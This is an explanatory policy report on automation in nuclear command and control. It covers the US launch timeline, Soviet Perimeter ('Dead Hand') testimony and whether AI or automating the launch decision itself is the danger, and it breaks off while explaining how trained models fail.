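# Automation in Nuclear Command and Control, and Whether Nuclear Powers Can Verify That No Hidden Doomsday Machine Exists

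## What is nuclear command and control, and what would it mean to automate it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a country's leaders learn of a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their forces. The American network has about 250 separate parts by some estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include warning satellites, radars, ground and airborne command posts, and hardened communications satellites. Because only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, the network has to bring information to one person, carry that person's order to the missiles, bombers and submarines, and prevent anyone else from giving such an order.

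Machines have done part of the work of nuclear command and control since the 1950s. A state could also let a machine order the launch, even without modern artificial intelligence. This raises two questions. The first is whether the danger comes from handing the decision to any machine, from something specific to AI, or from machines that influence a decision a person still formally makes. The second is how each nuclear power could know that its rivals have not built a machine that can launch without anyone deciding to, when they all closely guard the details of their command networks.

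### From a warning to a launch

The most detailed public timetable comes from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the American land-based missile. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) set out minute by minute how the United States would respond to incoming Russian missiles.

| Minutes after Russia launches | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the rocket plumes and send the data to command centres |
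| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that an attack is under way: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
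| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

These are one expert's estimates. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) takes several timings from Blair, so the two accounts are not independent. It also adds detail from interviews with Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official.

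The satellites detect the heat of a missile's plume, but some other things in the atmosphere and on the ground also stand out in the infrared, so the United States wants a second kind of sensor to confirm the warning. Radars do this by tracking the missile itself as a solid object. Specialists call this dual phenomenology, meaning that two independent sources rely on different physics, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, already described it as a critical feature that had been in place for many years. The satellites need about a minute to report and the radars need ten or more, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars have reported.

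Sensor warnings pass through a series of conference calls before they reach the president. In 1980 these calls had three levels. Duty officers used a missile display conference to discuss odd readings. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers. A missile attack conference would bring in the president, but nobody had convened one by then. Kehler described a similar process to Knight-Boyle, with more senior people joining as the warning holds up, although in a massive surprise attack the officers on duty would probably bring in the president at once. When the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference.

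A military aide follows the US president everywhere with a briefcase, the "Football", that holds a book of preplanned strikes. A former aide compared a simplified list of these options to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can choose a preplanned strike or ask planners for something new, though they would have time to prepare only a small strike. The president can always hold fire and gather more information instead, as Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) stress in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required.

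To order a launch, the president reads a code from a card to the command centre. The code proves the president's identity but does not launch the weapons. The centre turns the president's choice into a message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the message and codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check the authentication codes against a card from their own safe. Five two-person crews share control of each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if two of the five crews turn their keys. On a submarine, a launch reportedly requires four people. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

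In the table, the president has about seven minutes to think, out of a flight of roughly half an hour. Knight-Boyle puts it at less than ten. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, subtracts only the launch procedures (two minutes for land-based missiles, twelve for submarines), which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together. An attack from nearby submarines would leave less time. Blair (2007) put flight times at 12 to 30 minutes, and after a 12-minute flight the first warheads would land before the president in the table had ordered anything.

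### Five functions a machine could take over

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) reproduces the Pentagon's list of NC3 functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction, and force management. Much of this is peacetime work. It is easier to see what automation would change if we divide the wartime process into warning, decision support, the decision to use nuclear weapons, transmission of the order, and execution.

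Warning was the first function to use machines. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked early-warning stations to the centres that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Missile-warning radars followed in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) describes how warnings were handled under a 2011 instruction that Strategic Command later released. Either a sensor system or its operator could send out a notification, computers correlated the reports and discarded duplicates, and the result could pass from computer to computer as well as by voice. People have to set the system's sensitivity, and no setting eliminates false reports. Commanders in a regional war accept more of them in exchange for speed,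 while the standard for an attack on the United States itself is nearly error-free. People also still judge whether a report is real. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country depended on its warning computers but was "not controlled by them", because only trained personnel could direct any action. Fully automating warning would remove those personnel from the process.

Decision support means gathering, interpreting and ranking information and options for the person who decides. Officers, lawyers and planners do most of it today. An automated version would merge the incoming reports and recommend a strike. Pranay Vaddi, a former US National Security Council official, gave the example in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* of a system that might advise that certain targets matter little for the president's political aim, or that other weapons have already destroyed them. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025),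 in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that most discussion of AI in NC3 concerns warning, decision support and targeting, and that hardly any of these uses would involve the launch order itself.

The employment decision is the choice to use nuclear weapons. Automating it means building an automatic launch system, which can order a launch when set conditions hold, without a human deciding at that moment. A semi-automatic launch system automates part of the path to launch but leaves at least one later step to a person. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that the employment decision is the function that should be kept off limits to AI. McGuire thinks people who shorten this rule to "no AI in NC3" have it "profoundly wrong", because AI will improve warning and detection.

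Machines have long handled transmission. In 1961 the United States developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes to its forces if leaders could no longer send them by ordinary means. Such a relay makes no decisions as long as a person has written the order and launched the relay, but it can still pass on the wrong message. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

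In the execution step, crews use their keys to launch the missiles. If this step were automated, missiles would fire on receiving a valid message, with no crew to check it or refuse. The design rules for American warheads in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* are an obstacle to this. They require that one of the two switches isolating the firing system open only on a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon may not store. These rules apply only to US weapons. Vaddi raised a subtler case, in which a president approves one broad option and autonomous weapons already near the enemy then find and strike the individual targets. A human would still decide to use nuclear weapons, but only once and in general terms. The United States has no nuclear delivery system that works this way.

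### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* when a machine cannot act unless a person authorises it, and *on the loop* when the machine acts unless a person stops it. A human is *out of the loop* when the machine needs no permission and nobody can intervene. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the definition of *in the loop* to a 2012 Defense Department policy on weapons in general.

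On Blair's timetable, a president in the loop would have to order a launch at minute 17 for the missiles to fire. If the president were on the loop instead, the missiles would fire at minute 17 unless the president forbade it, even if a dead telephone line kept the veto from getting through.

All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control in some form, but Su and colleagues find little clarity about what any of them means by it. Keeping a human in the loop also does little to guarantee room for judgment. In 2007 Blair called much of the American and Russian decision process "quasi-automatic", a matter of going to war by checklist, even though he was describing procedures that people follow.

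### Why the minutes are so few

The time pressure comes from the US option to *launch on warning*, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads explode. Americans often call this launch under attack. Missile silos cannot move, so a president who waits may lose the missiles inside them. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* opens with retired General Michael Hayden's remark that the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debate. The end of the Cold War did not change the alert status of the Minuteman force, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

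A state with a secure *second strike* has less reason to rush a decision to launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020) defines a second strike as the ability to attack after absorbing an all-out first strike. Submarines at sea provide much of this ability because they are hard for an attacker to find. Chambers and colleagues write that the better a state's forces can survive, the less the state loses by riding out an attack and deciding afterwards.

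Weapons that survive an attack are no use if nobody survives to order their use. A *decapitation strike* aims to kill the leaders or cut the links that retaliation depends on. In terms of decision time, Chambers and colleagues rate an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat. The United States has responded by putting more people in more places, including alternate command centres and aircraft that can take off within minutes and command the forces from the air. An automatic launch system would address the same threat with a machine instead of more people.

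### Always and never

The Defense Department requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* explains that, for the "always" requirement, Strategic Command measures the probability that crews receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out.

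These two goals conflict because any lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. The voting rule for land-based missiles is a compromise. It prevents a single rogue crew from launching but still allows a launch if three crews are dead or unwilling.

Automating the employment decision would serve "always", because dead leaders or reluctant officers would no longer prevent retaliation. It would weaken "never" by increasing the risk of a launch on a genuine order that rests on a mistaken belief. The one-in-a-billion figure does not cover this risk, because it concerns only accidents to the weapon. Knight-Boyle argues that the American system guards against such orders by relying on people's judgement and willingness to object.

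### What counts as a doomsday machine

A doomsday machine, as the term is used here, has three features: a preset trigger, no human decision at the moment of launch, and no recall. If a person must decide at that moment, the result is an ordinary launch decision, perhaps a very hasty one. A system that launches automatically unless someone calls it off after the trigger has tripped still has a human on the loop. Recall here means stopping the launch after the trigger, since no ballistic missile can be called back in flight. The E-4B command aircraft, nicknamed the "Doomsday Plane", and the Football, which Knight-Boyle calls a portable doomsday machine, do not qualify because both exist to keep a person able to decide.

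*Automation* means a machine carrying out a fixed rule that somebody wrote, which does not require AI. For example, a rule could be to send the launch order if satellites and radars both report a large attack and the capital does not answer for ten minutes. Relays and timers could have done that in the 1960s. *AI* means a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a model that has learned from past launches what an attack looks like. It might replace one condition in the rule, or the whole rule. The boundary between automation and AI is a little fuzzy, since by 1980 the American satellite system was already comparing each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles.

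Fixed rules and trained systems fail differently. Engineers can read and debate a fixed rule, but the machine will follow it even in situations its designers never imagined. A trained system may cope better with variety, but nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its code. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that interactions between several AI models can produce outcomes that no one programmed. Few nuclear crises have occurred, so training data is also scarce. A state could therefore keep a promise to exclude AI from the launch decision but break a promise not to build an automatic launch system, by building one that follows fixed rules.

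### Russia and China

Outsiders know much less about the other chains of command. China is adding recent technology to a much simpler network than the American one, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*. Su and colleagues report that in China "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas the American definition includes planning and decision-making, so American and Chinese officials who discuss AI in "NC3" may mean different things. Russia's system looks more like the American one. Blair described both countries' warning and command systems as geared to launch on warning, with both presidents under enormous pressure to decide within minutes. But Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even after a decapitation strike.

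## Have automatic launch systems ever been built?

As far as outsiders know, no state has come closer to building an automatic launch system than the Soviet Union. In the mid-1980s it put Perimeter into service, a system that could send launch orders to the country's land-based missiles after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. People who worked on Perimeter have given conflicting accounts of what a few officers in a bunker had to do before those orders went out. The better-supported account is that the officers had to decide whether to send them, which would make Perimeter semi-automatic. Soviet engineers also designed a fully automatic version that needed nobody in the bunker, but the high command apparently rejected it.

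Most of the public evidence comes from a handful of people. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent thirty years in the General Staff and the Strategic Rocket Forces (the service that runs the land-based missiles), helped build Perimeter and later spoke openly about it. He was the main source for the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote about the system in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, later wrote Yarynich's obituary (Hoffman, 2012), so the book probably relies on him too. Blair, the former American launch officer, brought the system to public attention in the United States in 1993. Around the same time, John Hines, a researcher working under a Pentagon contract, interviewed Soviet generals and engineers. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) warns that some of these interview records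 are summaries written from notes or memory.

Thompson found only a few more people willing to confirm that Perimeter existed, including Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former space official, and Vitali Tsygichko, a defence adviser. When he raised the subject in Moscow with Vladimir Dvorkin, another veteran of the rocket forces, the interview ended almost at once. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* described the same reluctance among senior American officials.

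### A rocket that carries orders

Perimeter began as a backup for sending launch orders. According to Missilery.info's *Command Missile System (15P011) Perimeter System (15E601) with 15A11 missile*, Soviet planners in the early 1970s feared that an enemy could jam the links between the General Staff and the missile crews. They proposed a missile with a powerful radio transmitter that would broadcast the orders as it flew.

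Living leaders can use such a command rocket to get their own order through. *Dead Hand Revealed* (Rijmenants, 2010) summarises an interview with Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, who described two ways of launching the rockets. In one, the leaders detect an attack, have no time for normal launch procedures and fire the command rockets centrally. In the other, the leaders remove a block in advance, and sensors fire the rockets if they register an attack. Only the second is strictly the "Dead Hand", though writers often use that name for the whole of Perimeter. A state could build the command rocket without the sensor trigger.

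The best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reported that American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that day, fired forty minutes apart in what looked like a routine exercise. Blair's sources told him that the General Staff had activated the system from a mock war room in Leningrad, and that a radio station near Moscow had then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew until it was within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. One of those missiles then launched from its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

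The two flights are good evidence that the relay worked, but they don't show who or what at the radio station approved the order. Blair relied on his interviews for that. American officials corroborated "key details" of what the Russians told him, but he did not say which.

Sources also differ on when Perimeter entered service. Blair gave 1984 in a 2003 Washington Post article, which Slate quoted at length in 2007. Thompson says the system came online in 1985, and a book review that Slate also quoted gives January 1985. In *Interview with Colonel General* (Hines and Mishulovich, 1992), Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, mentioned a system developed in 1977 that could order missile launches. It may have been a forerunner of Perimeter. Some of these people may be counting from different milestones, such as a finished design,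 a successful test or the first day on duty.

### From the switch to the launch order

Thompson's account of Perimeter's logic is a chain of conditions, and each one matters only if the one before it holds.

First, a senior official has to switch the system on during a crisis. Until then it is more or less dormant. In Blair's version, the General Staff does this by sending a "fail deadly" message to the radio station, which in a real war would probably be a bunker about forty miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff normally withholds so that nobody lower down can launch without authority. With that part, the station can assemble a valid launch order without further help from Moscow.

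Every witness who describes the working system includes this step, even those who make the rest sound most automatic. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set the system off, Korobushin answered that it was not on and would be activated only during a crisis. But a crisis can last a long time. Kataev, who sat in on the Korobushin interview, said his department had regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night. He did not claim that anyone switched Perimeter on in those years.

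Once active, the system checks for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Korobushin lists light, radioactivity and overpressure, and Kataev lists flash, seismic shock, radiation and atmospheric density. The lists overlap enough to be believable, and in all three the sensors detect the effects of warheads that have already exploded. Perimeter therefore differs from launch on warning, which relies on detecting missiles still in flight. A flock of geese can look like a missile on radar, but it would not trigger seismic or radiation sensors.

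If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether any line to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and some time passes with no further sign of attack, Perimeter shuts down, because officials who can order a counterattack themselves are presumably still alive. Thompson put this waiting time at between fifteen minutes and an hour, but he hedged the figure, and it seems to rest on his interviews alone.

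If the lines are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, skipping every layer of command in between. Thompson imagines the person on duty could be a minister whom the leadership sent there when the crisis began, or a 25-year-old officer just out of the academy.

The remaining steps are automatic. In Blair's description, a buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which record it and launch themselves. They fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order to the modern classes of land-based missile, including those on trucks, which launch without any action by their crews. The designers expected that the command rockets would have to survive a nuclear attack before launching. Korobushin said that their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, while ordinary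 missile silos were rated at a little over 100.

Perimeter could only launch whatever was left of the existing Soviet arsenal. That would have been enough to destroy the United States, but a Soviet leader could have ordered the same strike if communications still worked. The doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, by contrast, consists of about fifty cobalt-jacketed hydrogen bombs that would poison the whole planet, and it goes off automatically after any nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.

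### Who takes the last step?

By the definition used here, a leader who switches Perimeter on in a crisis has not yet made the employment decision, because nobody knows whether an attack will come. Whether the system counts as automatic therefore depends on whether people in the bunker make that decision. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, the account on Hoffman's website, three surviving duty officers make it, but other accounts differ.

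| Who | Date of account | What happens at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, to Hines and Mishulovich | 1992 | Sensors set off the command rockets and nobody needs to push a button |
| Blair | 1993 | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures"; everything else is automatic |
| Kataev, as summarised by Rijmenants | Published 2009 | Sensors fire the rockets once leaders have removed the block |
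| Blair, as quoted by Slate | 2003 | One person in a bunker in the Urals receives the authority and the means to launch |
| Yarynich, to Thompson | 2009 | The people in the bunker are able to launch, but need not |
| Hoffman | 2009 | Three duty officers decide |

Blair's wording changed between 1993, when he wrote of warheads that could be "launched automatically", and 2003, when he wrote of "semi-automatic retaliation". The two descriptions are closer than these labels suggest, since both put people in the bunker. The 1993 description has operators working through a procedure, while the 2003 one gives one of them a choice. Blair also had more information by 2003, including diagrams and notes on the Urals command posts from senior officers of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles during the Cold War.

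A third statement makes this slightly less clear. In *MAD Fiction*, a book review, Blair (2014) says that the Soviets built an apparatus that "automated retaliation". But he made the remark in passing and cited his own 1993 article, so it adds no new evidence for the automatic version.

Yarynich gave the clearest testimony that humans made the launch decision. "If there are explosions and all communications are broken," he told Thompson, the people in the facility "can—I would like to underline *can*—launch." Hoffman's account, as summarised by Daily Kos (2009), agrees and adds that the officers had a checklist of three questions: whether the switch was on, whether they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three answers were yes, they had permission to fire.

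The accounts disagree on how many people were in the room. Blair describes a small team in one version and a single person in another, Hoffman describes three officers, and the Daily Kos summary gives three or four. The description of the room as a globe-shaped concrete bunker comes from Hoffman. These details don't affect the classification, but the disagreement shows how little outsiders have been able to confirm about the design.

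Following a checklist is a rather weak kind of decision. The officer would be underground and cut off, trained to follow checklists, with every instrument indicating that his country had just been destroyed. Thompson asked Yarynich whether anybody in that position would launch. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." He helped build the system, so his answer suggests that its designers did leave the outcome open. It also means that the safeguard depended on the temperament of whoever was on shift. If officers were ordered to launch whenever the three items were ticked, Blair's word "mechanical" would be a fair description. Their written instructions would settle the point, but Russia has not released them.

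If Yarynich is right, Perimeter was a system for delegating the power to start a nuclear war. It checked whether certain conditions were met and, if they were, passed that power to some unknown officer.

### The version with nobody in the bunker

Korobushin, however, told Hines in December 1992 that Russia had a system in place that would automatically launch every remaining missile, even if an attack had destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders. He called it the Dead Hand. Under the definitions used here, it would be a doomsday machine once someone switched it on, unless someone could call off the launch after the trigger.

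Nine months later Hines asked Viktor Surikov, who had spent over thirty years building and testing missiles and their control systems, about the system. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed the Dead Hand. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would have launched the command rockets if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. His institute's director approved the concept, as did Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary in charge of military industry. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Hines and colleagues recorded Surikov as saying that Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told Hines that the system existed.

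The two men cannot both be right if they were talking about the same device. The historian Smith (2009), in a blog post that shares its title with Hoffman's book, *The Dead Hand*, thought the interviews raised a real possibility that the Soviets had removed human control altogether. In Kataev's description, too, the final decision rests with the sensors. But what Korobushin said could have several innocent explanations. He was answering a question about an American directive on nuclear targeting, which according to published accounts included early strikes on the Soviet leadership. He may therefore have meant only that no *leader* would have to push a button, and left out the duty crew. Or he may have described the design he knew best without mentioning that a different one was chosen. The record of his interview is also shaky, because Ellis Mishulovich wrote it up in English from notes of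 an hour's conversation in Russian. Its tense changes from one sentence to the next, with Korobushin saying first that the system is in place "right now" and then that it "would have been triggered" by its sensors.

The evidence that the automatic system was rejected is stronger, though not overwhelming. Surikov is the only source for Akhromeev's part in it and for Korobushin's advice, but he had little obvious reason to say that the army had rejected his own work. Yarynich separately told Thompson that before 1985 the Soviets had designed several systems that could strike back with no human involvement, and that the high command turned them all down. Hoffman likewise writes that the leadership had "second thoughts" about full automation. Surikov gave no reason for the decision. The usual explanation, that even Soviet planners thought it too risky to leave the matter to computers, comes from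 the Daily Kos summary of Hoffman.

Hines dated Akhromeev's decision to some time after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff. The successful rocket test came that November, so the relay may have been flying before the generals had decided what should be allowed to trigger it.

### The American relay

The United States also had command rockets. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System entered service in 1963, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*. The system carried radio transmitters on small Blue Scout rockets at first, and on modified Minuteman missiles from the late 1960s. Like Perimeter's rockets, these would have flown over the missile fields broadcasting a launch order. The Air Force retired the system after President George H. W. Bush took American nuclear forces off their Cold War alert in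 1991.

The American system differed from Perimeter in how the launch order got into the rocket. Blair explained that a flying command post, probably the one codenamed Looking Glass, would have headed for Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, where six of the rockets were based. It would have radioed the launch order to all the Minuteman crews there, who would have fired their nuclear missiles. Crews in one squadron would also have read the order aloud into a device that recorded their voices in the rocket's transmitter, and then launched the rocket. The aircraft could also load a message and fire a rocket directly, but this was less reliable.

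No sensor could start this sequence. A person with authority had to give an order before it could be recorded, and a second group of people normally had to receive it and fire the rocket. The system automated the transmission of orders but not the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it was not an automatic launch system. Thompson notes that the United States also developed seismic and radiation sensors to detect nuclear explosions, so it had most of the parts of a dead hand. It never combined them, which he attributes to fear of accidents.

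After Air Force Magazine described a Minuteman launch procedure in early 2020, some readers concluded that the United States had a Dead Hand too. Minuteman crews are prompted every six hours to send their missiles a kind of stand-down signal. If a crew doesn't respond within ten minutes, the launch equipment switches to receiving orders from an airborne command post, on the assumption that the crew is dead. The War Zone pointed out that the missiles still need a valid launch code from outside. The aviation historian Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, added that no command post is normally in the air, that any other launch centre can answer the prompt, and that a missed response only leads to more inquiries. The mechanism does, however, allow a launch without the missile crew, who could otherwise check the order or refuse it.

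The two-crew voting rule for Minuteman squadrons has a similar complication. Blair writes that a single crew's vote starts a timer, and after at least thirty minutes the whole squadron fires unless a surviving crew among the other four vetoes the launch. In the terms introduced earlier, the first crew is in the loop and the others are on the loop. A person has still ordered the strike, and a crew has turned its keys.

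The United States relied mainly on people to ensure that it could retaliate if the president was killed. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, presidents gave certain generals and admirals advance authority to order nuclear retaliation, an arrangement called pre-delegation. The conditions, loss of contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, were much like Perimeter's. Pre-delegation was not a doomsday machine by the definition used here, because an officer had to judge the situation and give the order, but Blair called it America's own version of one, with "less technical gadgetry". It was not always clear which officers had the authority. President Kennedy neither renewed nor revoked the letters that Eisenhower had signed, and General Thomas Power, who ran the strategic forces during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that he could launch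 if he lost contact with the president.

### What is known of Perimeter today

Russia seems to have kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. Blair wrote in 2003 that a command post inside Kosvinsky, a granite mountain in the Urals, had recently come into use. It could send very-low-frequency radio signals through the rock to distant forces, and he regarded it as the critical link in the dead-hand network. If so, Russia was still spending money on the system more than a decade after the Cold War.

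In 2009 Thompson reported that Perimeter was still in place and that, according to Yarynich, it was being upgraded all the time. Yarynich was no longer sure whether the crew would use a button, a key or some other switch, so he is a much better witness on the 1980s than on anything later. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Thompson that Perimeter had become "just another cog in the machine". The article called the system "still armed", but in a KPBS (2009) interview published the same month, Thompson said that as far as he understood it was not switched on. The two statements are consistent if Perimeter was in working order but had not been activated.

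In December 2011, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, officially confirmed to the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to get an order to launchers that other signals could not reach. That description covers the relay function but not sensors or a bunker crew.

Karakaev spoke about automation again in December 2024 and said that replacing the human was impractical. This is the most direct recent statement from the officer who commands the missiles that Perimeter would launch, and it fits with Yarynich's account. However, a judgement about what is practical is weaker than a promise, and a later commander with better technology could judge differently. The Institute for Security and Technology (2019) published a description of the ordinary chain of command in which people are also in charge. A control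 centre in Moscow manages the use of nuclear weapons after the highest political and military leaders make a decision, but Perimeter exists for the case in which those leaders are dead.

The best-known recent reference to Russia's "Dead Hand" adds almost nothing to what is known about it. On 31 July 2025, after Donald Trump called the Russian economy dead in an exchange of insults with Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, Medvedev told him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Reuters (Osborn, 2025) explained the phrase as a reference to a "semi-automated" command system, as did DW. Trump then announced that he was moving submarines to "appropriate regions".

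Medvedev's full sentence was stranger than most of the coverage suggested. TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of 'walking dead'* (2025) translates him as advising Trump to think of his favourite zombie films and of how dangerous a dead hand can be, "even one that doesn't exist in nature". He could have been denying that the system exists, hinting to people who know that it does, or just making a pun. A taunt on social media is poor evidence about the state of a command network, and Karakaev's dull remarks are better evidence.

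### Poseidon, a different kind of autonomy

Discussions of Russian doomsday weapons often mention Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Vladimir Putin announced in March 2018. It is designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an enemy coast. Because it has no crew and is unlikely to have steady radio contact at depth, it would have to navigate on its own for most of the journey.

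People decide whether to launch Poseidon, which then navigates to its target autonomously. A ballistic missile also guides itself after launch, but in a simpler way. Poseidon's journey would take far longer than a missile's half hour, leaving more time for something to go wrong or for a government to want to recall it. It is not publicly known whether Russia could do so.

The distinction would no longer hold if a state sent such a drone to wait near an enemy coast with instructions to attack when it lost contact with home. The drone would then be an automatic launch system, because people would have set the condition for an attack but left a machine to judge whether it had been met.

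## Is the danger AI itself, or automating the decision?

The Soviet engineers who designed a launch trigger with nobody in the bunker did it with sensors, radio links and a fixed rule. They had no machine learning and didn't need any. Many analysts therefore think the danger lies in letting a machine make the employment decision, whatever kind of machine it is. Their argument goes like this:

1. A launch system is automatic if nobody decides at the moment of launch.
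2. A fixed rule running on old hardware can remove that human decision.
3. Many uses of AI in a nuclear force leave the decision with a person.
4. So to find out whether a state has an automatic launch system, one should ask who or what makes the employment decision, not whether the state uses AI.

Whether a system uses AI and whether it decides on its own are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

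| | A person makes the employment decision | A machine makes the employment decision |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | Computers track a possible attack and the president decides whether to retaliate | The fully automatic Dead Hand that Surikov designed and the Soviet high command apparently rejected |
| **AI** | Trained software defends command networks against hackers or predicts which missile parts will fail | No known example; it might be a trained model that judges whether an attack has killed the leadership and then sends the launch order |

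Most existing systems belong in the top left cell. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Perimeter belongs there too if Yarynich was right that the officers on duty could decline to fire.

Examples for the bottom left cell are accumulating slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say the Pentagon is bringing AI into areas including cybersecurity for NC3, though they think nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists other candidates, such as replacing missile parts just before they break, planning cruise missile flight paths in peacetime, and even auto-complete in the word processor that someone in nuclear command uses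 to write a report. Some uses could strengthen human control. The Defense Department continuously checks the people who handle nuclear weapons for debts, drinking, crime and other warning signs, and AI could flag cases for a human to review.

As for the bottom right cell, Lin writes that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision, with or without AI. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a serious proposal. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

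McGuire and Vaddi, the two former officials who spoke to ChinaTalk, both object to automating the decision for reasons that apply to any machine, with or without AI. Vaddi said that if nuclear use were only a matter of cold analysis, the United States could feed its war plan into a computer and let the computer do the rest. "We could have done that a while ago, really, without AI." He thinks it shouldn't, because the decision is political. A president has to judge whether the enemy's people will fight on after a strike, and what will happen at home. McGuire argues that keeping the president in charge means "a very stressful few minutes", while removing the president adds a lot of risk for little gain.

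But McGuire's limit applies only to the *first* decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he said, "all bets are off", and AI would probably make many decisions, possibly including further decisions to use nuclear weapons. Taken literally, this limit would not rule out a dead hand, which acts only after enemy warheads have exploded. Shanahan sets a wider limit, under which AI must not replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch.

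The argument shows that AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for an automatic launch system, but AI could still increase the danger. Alcohol similarly causes many car crashes, even though sober drivers also crash and most drunk drivers get home. AI could make an automatic system more likely to fail, make states more likely to build one, or make nuclear war more likely without any such system.

### How trained systems fail

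Lin explains that an engineer can't read a trained model like a fixed rule because the model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, which people generally can't translate back into rules. The model also works by correlation, so it can find that sensor readings resemble those from past missile launches, but it can't explain what caused them. If its data are bad, its answers will be bad, and the operators will notice only if they can check the answers against independent information they know to be correct.

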